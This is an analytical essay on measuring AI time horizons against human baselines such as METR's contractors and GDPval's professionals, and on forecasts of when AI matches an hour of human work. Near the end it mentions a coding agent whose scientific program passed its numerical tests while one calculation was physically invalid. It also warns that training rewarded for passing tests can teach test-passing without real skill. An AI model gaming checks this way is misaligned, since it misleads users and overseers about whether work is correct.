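Suppose a furniture shop owes £1,900 less VAT, a sales tax, for spring than for winter, and the owner asks why. The bookkeeper remembers that the shop bought a delivery van for £9,500 plus £1,900 of VAT, which it could reclaim. She finds the invoice, checks that the rest of the return looks normal and writes a two-line answer, all in ten minutes. A qualified accountant who has never seen the books needs 15 minutes to learn how the shop labels its accounts, half an hour to compare the two quarters and find the van, and another 15 minutes to check the VAT rule and write the answer. An average office worker might need an afternoon.

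If an AI system gets questions like this right half the time, its horizon is ten minutes, an hour or an afternoon, depending on which of these people is timed. Some of the disagreement about whether AI has passed the one-hour mark comes from comparing it with different people.

METR's times, like the accountant's, are for newcomers, so METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a system can do eight hours of an established employee's job. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, newcomers often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known, although METR had designed the tasks to need little background.

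### Contractors and maintainers on the same jobs

METR also compared newcomers with insiders directly. Its staff had to deal with recent bugs and requests in one of its own code repositories, and METR gave some of the same ones to outside contractors. The repository's maintainers scored the results from 0 to 1, where 1 means they could use the work as it was. The table shows the four tasks for which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports times for both groups.

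| Job | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 1 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical routine | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 |
| Do one part of a two-part request | 5 min | 69 min, on a slightly different version | 1 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long. The lowest ratio comes from a job the contractor did badly, so it would probably have been higher if METR had waited for usable work. But four jobs in one repository are very little evidence, and the ratio could be quite different in a law firm or a hospital.

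METR concludes that the contractors' times predict AI performance better than the maintainers' do. For OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of about 39 minutes, METR's curve with a slope of 0.6 predicts an average success rate on these four jobs of 80% from the maintainers' times and 33% from the contractors'. The model's average score was 43%, much closer to the prediction from the contractors' times.

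The contractors and the models struggled for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools. METR gives the example of a contractor who wondered what a particular program was. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code. A maintainer finished the job of commenting ten files in less than five minutes, but no model succeeded in about 30 attempts. So the time a newcomer takes may predict a model's average success fairly well and still be a poor guide to any one job.

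### GDPval's experienced professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval*, published in September 2025, compares the quality of work by AI systems and experienced professionals. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, in fields such as law, nursing, journalism and property. OpenAI chose the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within them, the mostly digital occupations with the highest total earnings.

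Professionals with at least four years' experience in the occupation, and 14 on average, wrote the tasks. OpenAI accepted fewer than a tenth of those who applied. They based each task on their own work and included a written request, any files it needed and a finished product such as a report or spreadsheet. Other professionals reviewed every task, partly to check that someone else in the occupation could do it with the material supplied. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes two of the tasks: a government service representative answers an enquiry about a savings plan, and a supervisor at a private investigation firm combines two investigators' reports on an insurance claim.

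Most of the tasks take longer than an hour. OpenAI gives an average of seven hours, but a few very long tasks raise that figure. The median is four hours, and a quarter take two hours or less. The task writers reported the times, and reviewers in the same occupation checked them.

OpenAI's published scores come from 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation. Grading was blind, but graders could sometimes guess the source because Claude often wrote in the first person and xAI's Grok occasionally named itself. The table shows win-or-tie rates at launch and since then.

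| Date | Model | Wins or ties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 38.8% |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 47.6% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 74% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 67.3% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 80.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 84.9% |

The February figure is from Brand and Burnham, and the April ones are from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Newer models may not have improved on them. OpenAI's September launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, has no GDPval score in its table of professional tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own version of GDPval, found that Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on a chess-style rating. By the usual chess formula, Sol's work would win about 56% of comparisons with Astra's. Astra also took about half as many steps per task as Sol,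 so it may have scored lower because it did less work.

*GDPval* reports that models' win rates are highest on tasks of up to two hours and fall steadily as tasks get longer. It has no separate result for one-hour tasks, but the best models' win rates on them are probably above their overall rates.

### What a tie means

News reports sometimes overlook ties, where graders thought the two pieces of work were equally good. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives GPT-5's rate as 38.8% and says these rates show how often the AI did better than an expert.

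Because ties count in the AI's favour, a system exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If two equally good professionals tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% of comparisons and have a win-or-tie rate of 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro also tied 14% of its comparisons, but it won 60% and lost 26%, giving it a win-or-tie rate of 74%.

Work can lose the comparison and still be good enough to use, so the win-or-tie rate isn't a success rate either. OpenAI asked more professionals to rate a sample of GPT-5's losing work. They rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic, including about 3% catastrophic, a rating that covers errors such as insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. Their most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but the human's was better. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so roughly 18% of all its work both lost and was unfit for use. If everything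 that won or tied was usable, its success rate was about 82%, more than twice its win-or-tie rate.

Estimates of the time saved depend heavily on which tasks the professional has to redo. OpenAI calculated that if a professional spent 109 minutes reviewing each piece of GPT-5's work and redid every task on which GPT-5 lost, the work would go only 1.12 times as fast as without AI, even though GPT-5 itself was 90 times faster than the professional. If the professional redid only the 18% of tasks with unusable work, it would go about 2.2 times as fast.

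### Objections to GDPval

The tasks leave out much of what makes office work hard, because each is a single request with everything relevant supplied. Brand and Burnham think AI systems that improve on such tests will also become more useful in practice, but that a high score wouldn't mean AI could take over whole jobs. OpenAI accepts the limitation and tested its effect by cutting details, such as where to find the data, from the requests, which shortened them to 42% of their original length. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. But professionals rated 89% of the original requests as about as clear and detailed as real ones, so the full instructions may be less artificial than they seem.

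Some tasks also give the models the benefit of hindsight. More than half need web research, and about 5% are written as of a date that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

Graders may also be giving too much weight to presentation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1's win rate was 48% on slides but only 14% on plain text. GPT-5's win rate rose five percentage points when OpenAI told it to check its work carefully, especially the layout. Brand and Burnham point out that we don't know what OpenAI did to make graders judge as a paying customer would. The usual reply is that clients care about layout, and that a slide that cuts off half a chart is bad work. The plain-text tasks also come from different occupations,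 so they may be harder for other reasons.

Finally, OpenAI sells some of the models it tests. Deliberate bias is unlikely, since a competitor's model ranked first in the launch results. OpenAI has also published the 220 tasks so others can run them, and *GDPval* appeared at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. But a company can still choose which results to publish, so the missing score for GPT-6 Astra is a good reason to want an independent group to run the test.

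### What a good human baseline needs

A fair baseline needs enough people who are typical of the group they represent. They should have the same instructions and tools as the AI system. The physicians in Microsoft's study didn't, because they had to diagnose without reference works. Participants' pay should reward doing the task properly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* tells developers to report details of who took part and, if they summarise the human results differently from the AI's, to justify the difference unless they use a plain average.

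One strength of METR's human baseline is that its contractors worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents. METR also recorded their screens and discarded attempts that used forbidden AI tools. However, the sample is small, with about three successful attempts per task, and Witkin objects that METR recruited people mainly through its staff's contacts.

The weakest point of the human baseline is how hard people tried. METR admits that its pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Only 286 of about 460 attempts on the HCAST tasks counted as successes. METR calculated a horizon for the people in the same way as for the models and got about 90 minutes, although people could be paid for up to eight hours on a task. OpenAI's o3 had already passed that, at around 110 minutes. METR thinks the human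 figure is artificially low, and the comparison doesn't show that o3 was better than a professional who was really trying.

GDPval's baseline is much stronger on experience, perhaps too strong to represent ordinary professionals. Someone OpenAI chose from more than ten applicants is probably better than average, so a model that loses to them might still match a typical colleague. But each task has only one professional's work as its baseline, and that person may have done worse than usual. OpenAI says it paid the professionals well, but Brand and Burnham don't know how they were paid, and someone writing a task for a test may take less care than they would for a client. The professionals and the models also worked under different conditions.

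OpenAI could fix much of this by giving each request to two more professionals who are new to it, with the same files and a fixed time. Graders would compare their work with the original professional's, as they do for the models. If the new professionals won or tied only 45% of the time, a model that did so 85% of the time would be far ahead of an ordinary colleague. If they won or tied 80% of the time, because a complete brief helped them too, the model's lead would be small.

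### How the choice changes the answer

On software tasks like METR's, AI systems passed the one-hour mark in 2025, at a 50% success rate, if task length is the time a skilled newcomer needs. They passed it earlier if the measure is an average worker's time. METR thinks its contractors are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer. If the average engineer takes twice as long, every AI system's time horizon doubles, and even o1's exceeds an hour, rising from 39 minutes to 78.

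An hour of an insider's work is much harder to match. At the ratios METR found in its repository, a job that takes a maintainer an hour would take a contractor between five and 18 hours. GPT-5's horizon of about three and a half hours is below that range, and Claude Opus 4.6's twelve hours is near the middle. GPT-6 Astra's estimated horizon at 50% success is 40 hours, well above the range, but its 80% horizon of perhaps eight hours falls within it. The insider's advantage would be smaller on jobs that need less background knowledge.

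The professionals in GDPval based the tasks on their own work, but they also wrote the requests and included much of what a newcomer would have had to find out. In the furniture shop, a request written by the bookkeeper would probably mention the van, and then the accountant would need only about ten minutes too. GDPval therefore doesn't show that AI has already matched people who know the case.

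## How fast the gap has closed

Whichever people set the length of a task, a short horizon matters less if it is growing quickly. To turn a gap in task length into time, divide the target length T by the present horizon h and take the base-2 logarithm, which gives the number of doublings needed. Then multiply by the doubling time D:

wait = D × log₂(T/h)

METR's comparison of fields starts from March 2025, when the best horizon for computer use was about two minutes. An hour is 30 times as long, or about 4.9 doublings. At four months per doubling, agents would reach one hour in about 20 months, in November 2026. METR also described computer-use horizons as 40 to 100 times shorter and about two years behind. These descriptions agree at the same rate, since 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 21 to 27 months.

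The starting horizon could have been anywhere from one minute to two and a half, but this range changes the date by less than half a year. Starting from one minute, agents need 5.9 doublings to reach an hour, in about March 2027, while from two and a half minutes they need 4.6 and get there in September 2026. The doubling time matters more. METR found doubling times of two to six months in fields such as mathematics and programming, which give dates between January 2026 and August 2027 when starting from two minutes. *What is the t-AGI framework?*, an explainer on Ngo's scale, rated the systems of spring 2025 as one-minute AGIs and assumed a doubling time of seven months, which would put one-hour AGI in late 2028.

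Agents seem to have reached a 50% success rate on one-hour errands about when predicted. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had an estimated horizon of 38 to 52 minutes at that success rate. A horizon that started at two minutes and doubled every four months would have reached 27 minutes by then. Claude Fable 5.1 followed in September and fully completed 41.7% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. If its success rate falls with task length as Fable 5's did, its horizon is about 56 to 67 minutes, compared with a predicted 45.

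Some of this agreement is luck. METR's starting figure was rough, and if it had been one minute, the prediction for September would have been 23 minutes. Agents may also do worse on live sites than in either version of OSWorld. At 80% success, Fable 5's horizon was only four to 12 minutes, which is 2.3 to 3.9 doublings short of an hour. At the same pace, agents would reach one hour at that success rate between March and October 2027.

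### When systems first matched people

For each kind of work, the table shows when an AI system first did about as well as people in a test, how long the tasks take a person, and what happened outside the test.

| Kind of work | Time a person needs | First match in a test | In practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short office documents | 27 min | Early 2023, probably (GPT-3.5) | Smaller time savings, because people must check facts; articles that need reporting are untested |
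| Exam papers | 30 to 90 min per written question | March 2023 (GPT-4, US bar exam overall) | No proof that a model's marks predict its work |
| Diagnosis from written cases | About 12 min in Microsoft's test | October 2024 (GPT-4) | Promising under supervision in one clinic; poor when the public used chatbots alone |
| Software tasks | 1 hour | April to August 2025, at 50% success | Reached at OpenAI in 2026 at 50% success, not at 80% |
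| Legal research questions | 23 min | July 2025 (four AI products) | No blind test on clients' live questions |
| Professional documents (GDPval) | Median 4 hours | Between September 2025 and February 2026 | Untested where the worker has to find the background |
| Errands on ordinary software | 2 min | December 2025 | About half of everyday tasks completed on live sites |
| New games | 10 min | September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | Untested beyond games with fixed rules |

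Most of these matches were on tasks much shorter than an hour. Only the software tasks, the GDPval documents and the longest exam questions take a person an hour or more. For example, agents matched people on two-minute errands in December 2025, but probably couldn't finish half of the hour-long ones until about nine months later.

Once AI systems start to improve at a kind of work, they usually catch up with experts quickly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical time from well below experts to level with them at one to two years. It took 20 months on OSWorld and six months on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Margondai and colleagues trust a result more if an outside body graded it, as the olympiad's coordinators did in 2025, than if a company graded its own model. By that standard, the GDPval date is among the weaker ones in the table.

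Allowing more time can also reverse a result. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR uses, in which the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when each had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents were early ones, but the comparison shows why a lead at one hour is weak evidence of how agents would do on a week's work.

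Use has grown more slowly than test scores. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted that agents for personal errands would struggle to find many users in 2025, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* judges that prediction correct. Evidence from the software market is mixed. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. But purchased software's share of US investment rose.

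### Ngo's predictions of 2023

Ngo wrote in May 2023 that AI systems were a couple of years away from one-hour AGI. Two years later, the best systems were matching people at exams, diagnosis from written cases and short office documents, and were about to do so on legal research questions and one-hour software tasks. They were still failing most two-minute errands. On GDPval, the test closest to Ngo's definition, the best systems matched professionals by February 2026.

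He was therefore right to within a year for written work with a complete brief. He was too early if one-hour AGI has to include errands and new games, as his list does. His list also includes therapy, which none of the tests in the table covers.

In the comments under *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo also speculated that t would grow tenfold every 18 months, and said he could be persuaded to double or halve that figure. Tenfold growth every 18 months means that t doubles every 5.4 months and would go from a minute to an hour in 2.7 years, or by January 2026. Software horizons have grown somewhat faster, doubling about every 129 days since 2023, according to Malo and colleagues.

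Kokotajlo expected growth to start slowly and then accelerate. His median projection was that in 2026 AI systems would be doing pretty much every intellectual task of up to 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes. A later commenter in the thread judged that his view was holding up, because METR's time horizons were growing and perhaps accelerating. That judgment is fair for software but not yet for errands, at least at an 80% success rate.

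Ngo also expected AI systems to become able to do tasks of the same length fairly close together in time. He told a commenter that this wouldn't happen for all one-month tasks at once, but that the dates would be closer than someone who didn't use his framework would expect. Among tasks of an hour or less, more than three years separate the bar exam from the new games.

His most precise prediction was that, by the end of 2025, neural networks would outdo every human at "any computer task a typical white-collar worker can do in 10 minutes". He gave it a chance of more than 50%. He expected most of his predictions to come true in about two years, but allowed extra months because other people would apply different standards.

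The Manifold prediction market *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks* resolved to "no" in January 2026. Its creator had planned to invite counterexamples and judge them himself, treating ordinary users of the site as typical white-collar workers. Traders put the chance of a "yes" at 25% in January 2025 and 14% by that August.

The word "any" made the prediction very hard to fulfil, because a single ten-minute task that no model could do would refute it. One trader pointed out that published success rates describe the average case, while the question was about the worst case. Another asked whether websites that block bots would count.

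A more lenient version, about most ten-minute tasks, would have come closer to being true. METR's curve implies that Claude Opus 4.5 should have succeeded at about 88% of ten-minute software tasks in December 2025. For errands, the length of task that agents could finish half the time was two minutes in March 2025. If that length doubled every four months, it reached about nine and a half minutes by December, so agents should have finished roughly half of ten-minute errands. The estimates for Fable 5 imply a success rate of 70% to 82% on ten-minute errands in June 2026, so even the lenient version was not clearly true of errands half a year after the deadline.

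A commenter asked Ngo to revisit his predictions after METR published results on AI research tasks, but he gave no verdict in the thread.

### What forecasters expected of 2026

The best recent record of expectations is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) and members of the public. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May and asked for the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of 2026. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from the experts, 3.5 from the superforecasters and 3 from the public.

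METR added Claude Mythos Preview at three hours and six minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. That was already above the public's median forecast for the whole year and within half an hour of the other two medians.

The experts had in effect predicted a slowdown. They expected the 80% horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in the just over eight months left in the year, which is 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months. That is close to METR's average since 2019. If the horizon kept doubling every 129 days, as it has since 2023, it would reach about six hours by the end of December.

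The median expert on the panel also expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. GPT-6 Astra may have reached it in September 2026, with an estimated 80% horizon of about eight hours. If its curve is as flat as those of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, its 80% horizon is about four hours, which still exceeds all three groups' median forecasts for the end of 2026.

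Some forecasts have overestimated AI progress. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor checked a collection of public predictions about 2025 and found that most overestimated AI, though people who make bold short-term predictions are more likely to be optimists. The Planned Obsolescence blogger judged her own 2025 forecasts somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on AI companies' revenue. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that her software forecasts for 2026 seemed far too conservative within weeks.

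General opinion swung just as much. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many people doubted in 2025 that AGI was near, but in early 2026 many experts predicted an imminent explosion in AI's abilities. The article itself argues that AI had simply been getting a bit more useful every month for years.

The panel's answers about AGI suggest that it expects progress in software to spread slowly to other work. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, twenty years after the panel's date for a full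 day of software work. Only part of the twenty-year gap is due to doubt about whether skills carry over to other work, because this definition of AGI is also far stricter than Ngo's.

### Whether progress spreads to work that is slow to check

Extrapolating from software to other one-hour work assumes that progress on easily checked tasks carries over to work that takes a long time to check. People who accept the same measurements disagree most about this assumption.

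There is little doubt that the gap has narrowed quickly on easily verified tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes agents completing software jobs that would take people months or years, with only moderately sophisticated scaffolding. Some had no solutions online that the models could have learned from. But the claim covers only work that is easy to check.

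People who expect progress to spread from one kind of task to others argue that long tasks of every kind need some of the same abilities, such as keeping track of a plan and noticing mistakes. In his exchange with Ngo, Kokotajlo argued that companies could train systems mostly on shorter tasks, with a little extra training on longer ones, and the skills would generalise quickly. Ngo put more weight on the difficulty of training on long tasks, which takes more computing power and calendar time, so developers can collect less data.

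Games give the optimists some support. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after several months of play and about 112,000 steps, and that Fable finished a related game in June in about 50 hours. These games require remembering goals over a long period and are very different from programming. But they have a definite ending, so they are poor evidence about work that nobody can score quickly.

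Patel (2025), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, doubts that current systems can pick up the experience a worker gains on the job. He argues that a text summary of what someone has learned is a poor substitute, just as written notes wouldn't teach anyone to play the saxophone. In programming, for example, he says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an improvement they had worked out together because its summary of their session left out the reason for the change.

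Work can also pass every automatic test and still be wrong. Malo and colleagues cite the case of a physicist supervising a coding agent that was writing scientific software. The program passed its numerical tests, but the physicist found that one of its calculations was physically invalid. An agent rewarded in training for passing tests like these may get better at passing them without getting better at physics.

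Developers might not need progress on some tasks to spread to others on its own. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, argued on Patel's podcast that even if AI stopped advancing, developers could automate white-collar work one task at a time, because the work is so valuable and data on it is so easy to collect. Patel disagrees because he thinks much of what makes a worker useful is specific to one office and changes from month to month. Even so, he and the optimists are only a few years apart on some kinds of work. According to Taylor's collection, Patel's median date for an AI system that does his small business's taxes, including chasing people for missing invoices, is 2028.

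Results in 2027 should help to settle whether progress spreads to slow-to-check work. If it does, horizons for that work will double about as fast as those for software, and the ratio between the two will stay roughly constant, as it seems to have done for computer use. If it doesn't, software horizons will grow to months while the others barely move.

OpenAI's research tasks will give an early indication. The company's October figures imply an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. That horizon would pass an hour in June 2027 if it doubled every four months, but not until the middle of 2029 at the rate implied for March to October 2026. OpenAI would have to measure this on a fixed set of tasks so that changes in what staff delegate don't distort the result.

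METR's test-design task is closer to pure judgement, and the best models were borderline on it in late 2026. If progress spreads to tasks like this, models in 2027 should produce designs that METR's researchers choose to use.

Neither result would show whether the models had carried over skills from other tasks or the companies had trained them on similar work. To find out, researchers would need a task that is slow to check and for which nobody has collected training data, such as settling a boundary dispute from one family's letters and an unpublished survey. They would give it to each new model in 2027 and have experts grade the results blind. Targeted training could not easily explain steady improvement on such a task.
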